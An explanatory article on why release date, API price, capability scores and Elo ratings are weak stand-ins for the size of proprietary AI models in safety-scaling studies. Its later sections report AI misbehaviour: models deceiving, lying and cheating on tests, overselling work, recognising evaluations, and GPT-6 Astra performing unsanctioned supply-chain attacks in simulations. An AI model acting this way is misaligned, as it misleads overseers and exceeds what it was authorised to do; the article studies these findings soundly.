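# Release date, API price and capability scores as stand-ins for the size of proprietary AI models

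## Model size, its substitutes and what a scaling effect is

The companies behind the best-known AI language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer publish the sizes of their leading models. Researchers who want to know whether larger models behave more safely therefore plot safety test results against things they can look up: a model's release date, the price of using it, its score across a set of standard tests (benchmarks), or its rating in a public voting contest. These charts often show a clear trend, but its cause is harder to establish because each of these quantities also varies with many factors other than size.

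A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer tunes until the model predicts text well. Its scale has three parts: the number of parameters, the amount of training text (counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words), and the compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The three hang together. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) uses an approximation from earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues:

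C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so even "number of parameters" can mean either total parameters (all those the model stores) or active parameters (those it uses for a given token). DeepSeek V3.2 stores 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that total parameters are a better predictor than active parameters of how many obscure facts such models know. This finding concerns stored facts and may not extend to whether a model refuses a harmful request.

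Predicting text is also only the first stage of training. Developers then put the model through post-training, which includes the safety training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. They decide how much safety training to do separately from how large to make the model, so a small model can receive far more of it than a huge one. This causes much of the difficulty with these charts.

The practice of plotting results against scale comes from research on capability. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training set grow, and how developers use small training runs to forecast large ones. In one case a team accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousand times less compute. If safety followed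 a similar curve, researchers could learn something about larger, unbuilt models by testing today's. But several studies have found that the capability curves hold only while the make-up of the training data stays the same, and there is no obvious reason to expect a safety curve to be more reliable.

### What developers publish and what researchers use instead

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes, training duration and training code for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on transparency. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, which includes its size. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency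 Index* (2025), the paper behind those scores, finds that training data and training compute are among the subjects companies are most opaque about.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do not have this problem, so one sound response is to restrict any analysis of size to them. *Code Red!* (2025), which tested 70 models on harmful programming requests, excluded every model of unknown size from its size analysis. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave harmful instructions to 72 models controlling a simulated hospital robot, and could relate size to safety for only 46 of them. This restriction removes many of the most capable systems. Researchers also still tend to guess how large proprietary models are. *Code Red!* adds that the excluded proprietary models are "generally believed to be larger"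 and would probably strengthen its trend. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for safety evaluation, calls OpenAI's GPT-4o the biggest model in its comparison, although OpenAI has never published the model's size.

The alternative is a substitute axis, and four are common.

- Release date is public for nearly every model, so Nakao and Takemoto could use it for all 72 of theirs.
- API price is what a developer charges, usually per million tokens, when other software calls the model over the internet; *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) adopts it explicitly because closed models come without parameter counts or compute estimates.
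- A capability index boils a model's results on many benchmarks down to one number, as Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did in order to compare safety tests with general ability.
- An Elo rating comes from people who vote for the better of two models' answers; *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) took its ratings from the voting site LMArena to represent general performance.

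Some researchers instead try to estimate the hidden size, as Li's method does by counting obscure facts. None of the four substitutes measures scale, and careful users admit this. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) sorted 30 models by price but warned in the same passage that price is a market characteristic and does not measure training compute or investment in alignment (the work of making a model behave as intended).

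### Correlation, rank correlation and R²

Most studies sum up the chart in a single number. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, r, measures how closely the points lie along a straight line. It runs from −1 for a perfect falling line, through 0 for no straight-line trend, to 1 for a perfect rising line. *Code Red!* reports r = −0.27 between model size and the number of harmful answers, so larger models gave somewhat fewer of them, with a lot of scatter.

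Squaring r gives R², the share of the variation in the quantity on the vertical axis that a straight line accounts for. For *Code Red!*, R² is about 0.07, so the line leaves about 93% of the variation in harmful answers unaccounted for. By contrast, *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports r = −0.963 and R² = 0.927 between the logarithm of parameter count and the rate of sycophantic judgements in small open-weight models that score images. The paper describes size as "explaining" 92.7% of the variance, which is standard usage but means only that the points lie close to the line. Its p-value of 0.002 implies a sample of about six models, so adding one or two more could change R² considerably.

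Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) is calculated from the rank of each value instead of the value itself. It measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls as the other rises, regardless of the amount, so a curved relationship or one extreme model affects it less. This makes it useful for sizes and prices, where the largest value may be a thousand times the smallest. Nakao and Takemoto measured a violation rate, the share of responses that broke medical ethics (lower is safer). Its rank correlation was −0.357 with size among the 46 open-weight models and −0.612 with release date among all 72 models.

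None of these numbers measures how steep the line is. A trend of one point per year can have the same r as a trend of twenty points per year. The numbers also don't show whether one variable causes the other.

### Three questions behind one chart

People ask at least three different questions about a chart on which safety rises from left to right, and each question needs a different horizontal axis.

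*Does greater size cause safer behaviour?* This is the question about a scaling effect, a change in behaviour that greater scale causes while the rest of the training recipe stays fixed. König and colleagues give the general form. Let ψ be a training recipe, covering everything the developer controls (architecture, data, even random seeds), let a be some change to it, and let y be the outcome. The effect of the change is then

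τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

or, in words, the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome of the same recipe without it. For a scaling effect the change is "train it larger". The axis that suits this question is real size, among models that share a recipe. The Pythia models come close to the ideal: as *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) describes them, they share data, architecture and training procedure and differ only in parameter count. They are also small, at 12 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody outside a few companies could afford the same exercise at the top of the range.

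Models that one developer sells side by side are the next best option, but results from one family may not hold for another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined how models give way when a user pushes back. The change with size was a step across five of Alibaba's Qwen models and a gradual increase across three of Meta's Llama models, and the paper concludes that training data or post-training shapes the behaviour substantially. The three Llama models also descend from a common parent, so they are not really separate training runs.

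Release date is the right variable for studying whether newly released models are safer than older ones, and here it isn't a proxy for size. A hospital deciding whether to upgrade, for example, doesn't need to know how parameter count affects safety. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) followed seven model families through three successive releases each, on 119 programming tasks with tests for both function and security. In every family, the newest release wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest did.

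*Are models of equal capability equally safe?* A capability index suits this question, and the vertical spread between models at the same index value matters more than the slope. The answer can differ from the one about new releases, even within a single dataset. De Moura and colleagues also tracked the gap between how often a model's code works and how often it both works and is secure. Google's newest flagship wrote more secure code than its predecessors, but it was hardly safer for its level of skill. On a single attempt, the gap did not narrow significantly, because the share of code that worked had risen almost as fast.

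Neither price nor Elo fits any of the three questions very well. Price is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether paying more brings better behaviour, and Elo to someone who wants to know whether the models people like best are also the safe ones. Both are reasonable questions, but it is a mistake to draw a conclusion about size from a chart made to answer one of them.

### How a substitute axis gets its slope

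A small model of the safety score makes the mistake precise. Suppose that

S = a + b·log(size) + c·P + noise

where S is the safety score (higher is safer) and P is the amount of safety-relevant post-training, on whatever scale one likes. With logarithms to base ten, b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in size adds when post-training stays the same. This b is the scaling effect. The number c is what one more unit of post-training adds at a fixed size.

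Now plot S against some substitute X and fit the usual least-squares line. Its slope is the covariance of S and X divided by the variance of X. The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, the constant a contributes nothing, and the noise contributes nothing on average as long as it is unrelated to X. That leaves

slope of S on X = b × (slope of log(size) on X) + c × (slope of P on X)

The slope of the line on the chart therefore equals the effect of size multiplied by how fast size grows along the axis, plus the effect of post-training multiplied by how fast post-training grows along it.

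Suppose there are four invented models and size has no effect, so b = 0. We use a = 40 and c = 5 and leave out the noise.

| Model | Years after first release | Size (billion parameters) | Post-training P | Safety score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 1 | 45 |
| B | 1 | 32 | 2 | 50 |
| C | 2 | 100 | 5 | 65 |
| D | 3 | 316 | 8 | 80 |

Log(size) grows by 0.5 a year and P by 2.4 a year. The slope of safety on release date is therefore 0 × 0.5 + 5 × 2.4 = 12 points a year, all of it from P. The correlation between safety and release date is 0.98, R² is 0.96 and the rank correlation is 1. A chart that used date as a stand-in for size would appear to show a strong scaling effect, even though size has no effect on safety in this example.

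Knowing the true sizes would not help much. With log(size) on the horizontal axis, the line through the same four models rises 24 points for every tenfold increase in size, again with r = 0.98, because the larger models also had more post-training. The estimated effect of size can also have the wrong sign. If b is −10, so that each tenfold increase in size makes a model ten points less safe, safety still rises with release date, by −10 × 0.5 + 12 = 7 points a year.

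Something close to the b = 0 case could explain real data. *Code Red!* first interprets its falling trend in harmful answers as a sign that scaling up makes models safer, but later offers another explanation, that organisations with the money to train very large models also have the money to invest in alignment. The same study has evidence that c is well above zero. Its 70 models included versions of existing open-weight models that outside groups had trained further on data with the refusals removed. Most of these gave more harmful answers than the originals, although their size had not changed. *SAGE* found no apparent trend with size and attributed the differences between model families to how far each developer prioritised safety.

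P is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both the axis and the safety score and so creates or hides a trend. A date axis is slightly different because P does not influence the date, but developers do more post-training as the years pass, which has the same effect on the slope. König and colleagues identify calendar time as a prominent source of confounding in capability research. Newer model families need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score, possibly because of better architectures, but over the same years developers also tuned their training data towards the benchmarks' tasks.

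The standard remedy is to include the confounder in the regression, which requires having measured it. Nakao and Takemoto included both size and release date in a regression on 45 open-weight models from four families. An increase of one standard deviation in log(size) was associated with a violation rate 10.5 percentage points lower at a given release date, and a release date one standard deviation later with a rate 13.0 points lower at a given size. This is better evidence for a scaling effect than either correlation alone. But the regression omits P, so if larger models released at the same time received more safety training, part of the 10.5 points belongs to c. Outsiders cannot run even this regression on proprietary models, because the developers publish neither size nor any measure of P.

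The formula adds the effects of size and post-training, which assumes that a given amount of safety training helps small and large models equally. If it helps large models more, b varies with how much post-training the models in the sample received.

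## Release date as the axis

Release date is the easiest substitute to collect, but almost everything about how developers train models also changes over time. Splitting the slope of a safety-against-date line with the formula above requires the yearly growth of both size and post-training. Outsiders have rough figures for the growth of training compute but none for post-training. Release date is also less closely related to size than it appears.

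### What changes from one year to the next

The largest training runs have grown fairly steadily. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models (the most capable of their time) at about fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% range is fourfold to sixfold a year since 2020. Two frontier models released two years apart would therefore differ in compute by a factor of about 25, or 16 to 36 across that range.

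This growth may not continue at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, contributing about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that the trend reaches in about 2027. Unless developers then add chips faster, a year on the date axis will correspond to a smaller increase in compute than it does now.

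Developers have also changed how they use compute. Since late 2024 they have released reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when this kind of training expanded rapidly. So the mix of changes in 2025 differed from that in 2023, and a straight line through both periods averages over the difference.

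Familiarity with safety tests also increases with release date. Once a test is public, or an incident has made a type of failure well known, developers can train later models on similar situations, and descriptions of the test may end up in the training text. A model can then do better on the test without behaving better elsewhere. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document for that model, on 3 September 2026 and revised it six days later to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. In the revision, OpenAI also warned that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

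| What changes | Yearly rate | Models the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | × 5 | Frontier language models since 2020 |
| Length of a training run | × 1.4 | Frontier language models since 2020 |
| Parameters needed for a given benchmark score | ÷ 11 | The most efficient open-weight models, February 2023 to April 2025 |
| Safety-relevant post-training | No published figure | |
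| Familiarity with safety tests | No published figure | |

### The Densing Law

The fall in the number of parameters a model needs matters most for anyone who uses date as a stand-in for size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured it with a quantity they call capability density:

ρ = N̂ / N

N is the number of parameters a model actually has. N̂ is its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density (N̂/N) of 2.

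To find N̂, the researchers trained a series of small reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve for how prediction error falls with size and training text. A second curve, fitted with the help of larger open models, relates prediction error to benchmark scores. Running the two curves backwards turns any model's score into an effective size. They did this for 29 open-weight base models (models before post-training) on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that the highest density at each date followed

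ln(ρmax) = A·t + B

where t is time and A is about 0.007 per day. The doubling time is ln(2)/A, or 99 days, which is about 3.3 months. The fit was close, with an R² of about 0.93. An update that covers February 2023 to April 2025, described in Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, puts the doubling time at 3.5 months.

At 3.5 months per doubling, a year brings 12/3.5 ≈ 3.4 doublings, a factor of 2^3.4 ≈ 11. If the best open model of some month has 70 billion parameters, a model released a year later could match its scores with about 6.5 billion, and one released two years later with about 0.6 billion. In a real example from Xiao and colleagues, MiniCPM-2.4B, released in February 2024, performed about as well as Mistral-7B, released the previous September, with 35% of the parameters. The fitted line predicts 41% for the 127 days between the two releases.

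A later model can therefore be much smaller than an earlier one of equal ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenfold increase in parameters adds 6 points of safety and that better post-training adds 10 points a year. Among flagship models that double in size every year, log₁₀(size) grows by 0.3 a year and safety rises by 6 × 0.3 + 10 ≈ 12 points a year. Among models of constant ability, log₁₀(size) falls by about 1.03 a year and safety rises by 6 × (−1.03) + 10 ≈ 4 points a year. Safety plotted against release date is about three times as steep for the flagship models, even though the effect of size and the improvement in post-training are the same in both samples.

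The law describes the densest open-weight model at each date, which may be far ahead of the typical release, and its growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks. It doesn't cover every capability, since Li found no such gain over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size can recall. The law is also limited to parameters, which are only one part of scale. Xiao and colleagues calculate effective size as if the reference model had trained on one trillion tokens, so a model trained on far more text gets a higher density even if its developer used no new techniques. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses as much compute as a 105-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion, by the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D. Some of the capable models of recent years that have few parameters took a lot of compute to train.

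### The best models or all of them

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which Epoch AI scores at 150.0, 144.2 and 139.8 on the ECI. A date axis puts all three at the same point, although their names suggest quite different sizes. GPT-5 nano scored below o1, which OpenAI had released almost eight months earlier.

Researchers can fit a line to every release or only to the models that set a new record, and the slopes may differ a good deal. Epoch AI's table has 15 OpenAI models from 2025, and a least-squares line through all of them rises by about 17 points a year. Five of them (o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2) beat every earlier OpenAI model, and a line through those five rises by only about 7 points a year. The full set gives the steeper line largely because OpenAI released low-scoring small models in the spring and only high-scoring ones in the last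 quarter. Without GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from April, the slope drops from 17 to 13.

A safety chart has the same weakness. If smaller models refuse fewer harmful requests, for instance, a company that releases its small models early in the period will appear to improve quickly, because the line through all releases partly reflects its product schedule.

The record line has a different problem when the vertical axis shows safety. It follows the safest model so far, so it can never fall, even if the typical model is becoming less safe. Plotting the safety score of the most capable model at each date is more informative, because that score can rise or fall.

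### Models that never get a release date

A chart of released models leaves out models that developers decided not to release, and safety results can be the reason. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

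Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, wrote that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's previous models at finishing hard tasks without help, but less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead without asking the user's permission. Beaumont (2026), in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, connects both changes to the model's greater persistence, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The next Astra model to appear on a date axis is GPT-6.2, whose safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out on 17 November. A chart of releases therefore goes straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 and leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra.

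Statisticians call this selection on the outcome: whether a model enters the data depends on the very thing the chart is meant to measure. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much it can matter. Suppose the safety scores of all the models a company trains follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the company releases only those that score above a bar k. The average score of the released models is then

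E[S | S > k] = μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (k − μ)/σ

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the share of the curve below z. Take a standard deviation of 10. In the first three rows below, the company trains equally safe models every year but raises its bar. In the last three, the bar stays put and the models get worse.

| Case | Average of all trained models | Bar | Share released | Average of released models |
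|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising bar, year 1 | 60 | 50 | 84% | 63 |
| Rising bar, year 2 | 60 | 60 | 50% | 68 |
| Rising bar, year 3 | 60 | 70 | 16% | 75 |
| Worsening models, year 1 | 60 | 50 | 84% | 63 |
| Worsening models, year 2 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 58 |
| Worsening models, year 3 | 40 | 50 | 16% | 55 |

With the rising bar, released models gain 12 points in two years even though the company hasn't improved at training safe models. With the fixed bar, a 20-point drop in the models themselves looks like an 8-point drop.

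Real selection has probably been much weaker than this so far, since Zeff describes the cancellation as rare. But developers also repair models before releasing them, which affects the chart in a similar way. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that early versions of Claude Opus 4 reached record rates of deception and that Anthropic mitigated most of this before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how new safeguards guide the pace of the company's development. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* places alignment testing during internal use, before outside customers get a model. If such checks are becoming stricter, the rising-bar case is more relevant.

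### One name, several dates

A model's release date can be ambiguous because developers often update a model and keep its name. Each dated version, or snapshot, may behave differently. Epoch AI lists three snapshots of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. It also lists three of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the spring and early summer of 2025, with ECI scores of 144.0, 142.5 and 146.2. These differences are within the margin of error, but safety training can change more between snapshots than general ability does. In October 2026 OpenAI updated two models under their existing names and published new safety results for them in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). A study that tests "GPT-6 Sol" in November but plots it at its original release date would assign the updated model's behaviour to the wrong date.

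Datasets can also give different release dates for the same model. Xiao and colleagues date Mistral-7B to September 2023 and Epoch AI dates it to May 2024, perhaps because the two tested different versions. At the rate given by the Densing Law, that eight-month difference changes a parameter estimate by a factor of almost five.

A release date also doesn't reliably show when a developer finished training. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that model also went to a limited set of organisations before the general public. Researchers have to choose between the date the first customer got access and the date of general release, and ideally they apply the same rule to all models.

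### The dispute over whether newer models behave better

Leike makes the best-documented case that alignment has improved. Anthropic's main measure is automated auditing. One AI model acts out a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a third model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (May 2025), and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

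Leike's explanation affects how to interpret the date axis. The early reasoning models were worrying because o1 often deceived in tests, o3 lied a lot, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests. Leike credits the later improvement to simple additions to post-training. To stop models from taking harmful actions when working as agents, Anthropic wrote some example data, some reinforcement learning prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 on, the problem fell to essentially zero. This is evidence that post-training had a large effect, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the effect of size, which is not part of Leike's explanation.

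Leike calls the audits "very imperfect", and one concern is that models may behave well because they recognise a test. Anthropic found a dataset that made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests and removed it. The resulting model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned, so Leike's best guess is that this awareness explains little of the progress in Anthropic's models. The guess doesn't cover other companies' models.

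Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, reaches a similar view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 essay. Barak writes that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. The "fake" graphs illustrate Barak's intuitions, so the essay is better evidence of what an informed insider believes than of the trend. Its claim is also about capability, so the pattern could hold even if size had no effect, provided developers improved capability and alignment over the same years.

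Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, disagrees about how well current models behave. Its author, who works at an AI safety research organisation, had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects. The models often oversold their work, skipped hard parts without mentioning it, and sometimes cheated. The essay acknowledges that this is one person's experience with an unusual kind of work. The newer model, Opus 4.6, left tasks badly unfinished less often than Opus 4.5, and the author thinks this was mostly because it could keep more text in view. It also cheated much more, but the author had started giving it harder tasks at about the time it came out.

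The essay objects more generally that a fixed set of test tasks doesn't give a like-for-like comparison across years. Models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of their ability, and that limit moves. Suppose, for illustration, that every model misbehaves on 30% of tasks near its limit and on 2% of easier ones. If half of a test's tasks are near the limit for this year's model, it misbehaves on 16% of the test. If only a tenth of them are near the limit for next year's model, its rate is about 5%. The chart shows a two-thirds drop, but users who have moved on to harder work still see 16%.

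Redwood Research adds that companies train towards the measures they have, so scores on those measures will improve whether or not the models do. Without specific work on alignment, the author would expect newer models to behave worse on tasks near their limit. In terms of the slope formula, this amounts to guessing that post-training hides a harmful effect of growing capability. Leike also attributes most of the measured trend to post-training, so the two disagree mainly about whether the trend carries over to difficult real tasks. The objection is strong on that point, but a safety test that gets harder as models improve could answer it. The essay has no data from such a test.

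A September 2026 result from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, goes against the optimistic trend. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for complete attacks, in which a model plants malicious code in software that others rely on. The rates were 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests.

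OpenAI had reported the opposite trend for two of the same models. In its test of whether a model oversteps its task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test in response to an incident involving the software-sharing site Hugging Face, one of several in 2026 in which AI systems carried out unauthorised cyber activity during testing. GPT-6 Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions across OpenAI's wider set of alignment tests.

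Both findings can be right, because how often a model oversteps depends heavily on the situation. Constantin reports that when AISI stated more plainly what was off limits, in the ten scenarios most likely to set off an attack, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The wording change made a bigger difference than the change from one model to the next. AISI also cautions that GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation. Newer OpenAI models seem to have improved on some tests of staying within bounds and worsened on at least one, which a single "safety over time" line would not show.

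Neither set of results isolates size, since the models also differ in training method. OpenAI also offers a GPT-6 Sol, so Sol and Astra are separate product lines, and the comparison may mix a change of product with a change of generation.

### Where the date axis is the right one

Several factors that make release date an unreliable measure of model size don't matter when the question is whether newly released models are safer than older ones. For example, if models behave better because developers improved post-training or held back a bad model, the public still gets better models.

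The chart should follow the versions that people use, with their usual filters on. AISI switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse to see what GPT-6 Astra would attempt. That is the right choice for studying the model's tendencies, but it doesn't measure the rate that customers would encounter. Tests written after a model's training are more convincing than older ones, and some of the tasks should get harder as the models improve.

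Forecasting from such a chart is riskier, because the trend lasts only as long as the developers' practices and methods keep working. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model when it launched in September 2026. Later that month, the company cancelled the model's successor because it behaved worse.

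## API price as the axis

A larger model takes more computation to run, so its API price should track its size more directly than its release date does. But this applies only to the part of the price that covers the hardware used to produce each token. The rest depends on how efficiently the company runs its servers and how much it can charge.

### From a server to a price per token

A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the active parameters from memory. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, all active and each stored in one byte (8-bit precision), would require reading 100 gigabytes per step. A server that reads 20,000 gigabytes a second could therefore run 200 steps a second.

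Using all of that for one customer would be very wasteful. Companies therefore batch requests: the chips read the parameters once and use them to compute the next token for many customers together. With 50 customers in a batch, the server produces up to 200 × 50 = 10,000 tokens a second. Suppose it costs $20 an hour and demand keeps it busy half the time, a utilisation of 0.5. Then

cost per million tokens = (20 × 10⁶) / (3,600 × 10,000 × 0.5) ≈ $1.11

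The price adds a margin m, the share of the price left after the serving cost:

price = cost / (1 − m)

At a margin of 50% the customer pays $2.22. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Serving cost per million tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.11 | $2.22 |
| Ten times the parameters | $11.11 | $22.22 |
| Batches of 100 | $0.56 | $1.11 |
| 4-bit precision | $0.56 | $1.11 |
| Server busy 80% of the time | $0.69 | $1.39 |
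| Margin of 75% | $1.11 | $4.44 |

A model's size strongly affects the cost of serving it, but so do other factors, such as numerical precision and batch size. A model with 400 billion parameters, run at 4-bit precision in batches of 100, costs the same to serve as the original.

The sum leaves out the memory that each customer's conversation takes up and the speed of the links between chips, which improve at their own rates. By an index listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Software also affects the cost of running a model. In June 2026, The Information's *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026) reported that OpenAI had more than halved this cost through internal optimisations.

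The margin depends on competition and on how a company wants to position a model in the market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from 21,024 list prices and finds that new models enter at prices close to those of the models they surpass. Developers may be assigning each new model to one of a few established price points, but similar serving costs could produce the same pattern, and list prices alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

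### Blended price

Developers charge separately for input (the prompt) and output (what the model writes). Output usually costs several times more, since the chips can process a whole prompt at once but must produce the answer token by token. To get one number per model, researchers take a weighted mean, the blended price:

blended price = w × input price + (1 − w) × output price

There is no standard value for w. Bonás and colleagues use 0.25 in Lumen-bench, so output counts three times as much as input. Zhu uses 0.75, which reverses that ratio. The choice of w can change the order of models, as two pairs from the Lumen-bench price list show (all prices in dollars per million tokens).

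| Model | Input | Output | Blended, w = 0.25 | Blended, w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Mistral Small | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 0.69 |

DeepSeek V3.2 is cheaper than Mistral Small with the first set of weights and more expensive with the second. The order reverses at w ≈ 0.58.

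Neither weighting suits an agent that works through a long task. The agent resends most of the same text at every step, and this text (cached input) is billed at a reduced rate that a blend of two prices leaves out. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the token use and cost of the model Kimi K3 on programming tasks at low reasoning effort. Output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the bill, while cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the bill.

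A model may not have a single list price. Zhu found a model with three at release: the developer's discounted launch price, the regular price that a marketplace recorded, and resellers' prices. For GPT-6 Astra, *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) had to apply double the input rate and 1.5 times the output rate to any request with more than 272,000 input tokens.

### Price per token and cost per task

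Some studies put the cost of a completed task on the axis instead. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gives the usual definition, which for a single run comes to

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

The output count includes reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Cost per task is a better measure for buyers but an even worse proxy for size, because it also depends on how many input and output tokens the model uses.

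The clearest evidence that cost can change without a change in model size comes from *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which tested OpenAI's Astra at medium and maximum reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the model processed six times as many prompt tokens, took six times as long and cost a median of 5.3 times as much on the same task, without scoring any higher. The two settings would appear as well-separated points on a cost axis, although the model's size is the same.

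Verbosity can also reverse which of two models is cheaper. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system that chooses the cheapest adequate model for each request, compared list prices with measured costs for eight models. Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower list price than GPT-5 nano but cost 29% more per query.

Claude Haiku 4.5 has a blended price of $4.00, compared with $11.88 for GPT-5.4, but it used 42.6 million input tokens in Lumen-bench's tests, while GPT-5.4 used only 10.7 million. Multiplying the recorded tokens by the list prices gives about $56 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $49 for GPT-5.4. These estimates ignore discounts for cached input. Token counts also aren't fully comparable, because developers split text into tokens in different ways.

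### When the price changes and the model doesn't

A price change to an existing model is a natural experiment. If the model's parameters stay the same, something other than size accounts for the whole change.

On 10 June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's forum notice, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), called it the "same exact model—just cheaper" and attributed the cut to improvements in the software that serves it. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, commented that the weights were the same and that the company had not reduced their precision (quoted in Willison, 2025).

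Charts usually show price on a logarithmic axis. Since both rates fell by a factor of five, any blended price did too, and the point for o3 moved left by

log₁₀(10) − log₁₀(2) = log₁₀(5) ≈ 0.7

If a fitted line rises by 10 safety points for every tenfold increase in price, cutting o3's price to a fifth lowers its predicted score by about 7 points, even though the model behaves the same. A study therefore has to record the date of its prices as well as the prices.

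Better software was probably not the only reason for the cut. Neowin (2025), a technology news site, pointed out that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro already offered nearly the same performance at a quarter of the price. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 80% cut came from lower costs and how much from a thinner margin.

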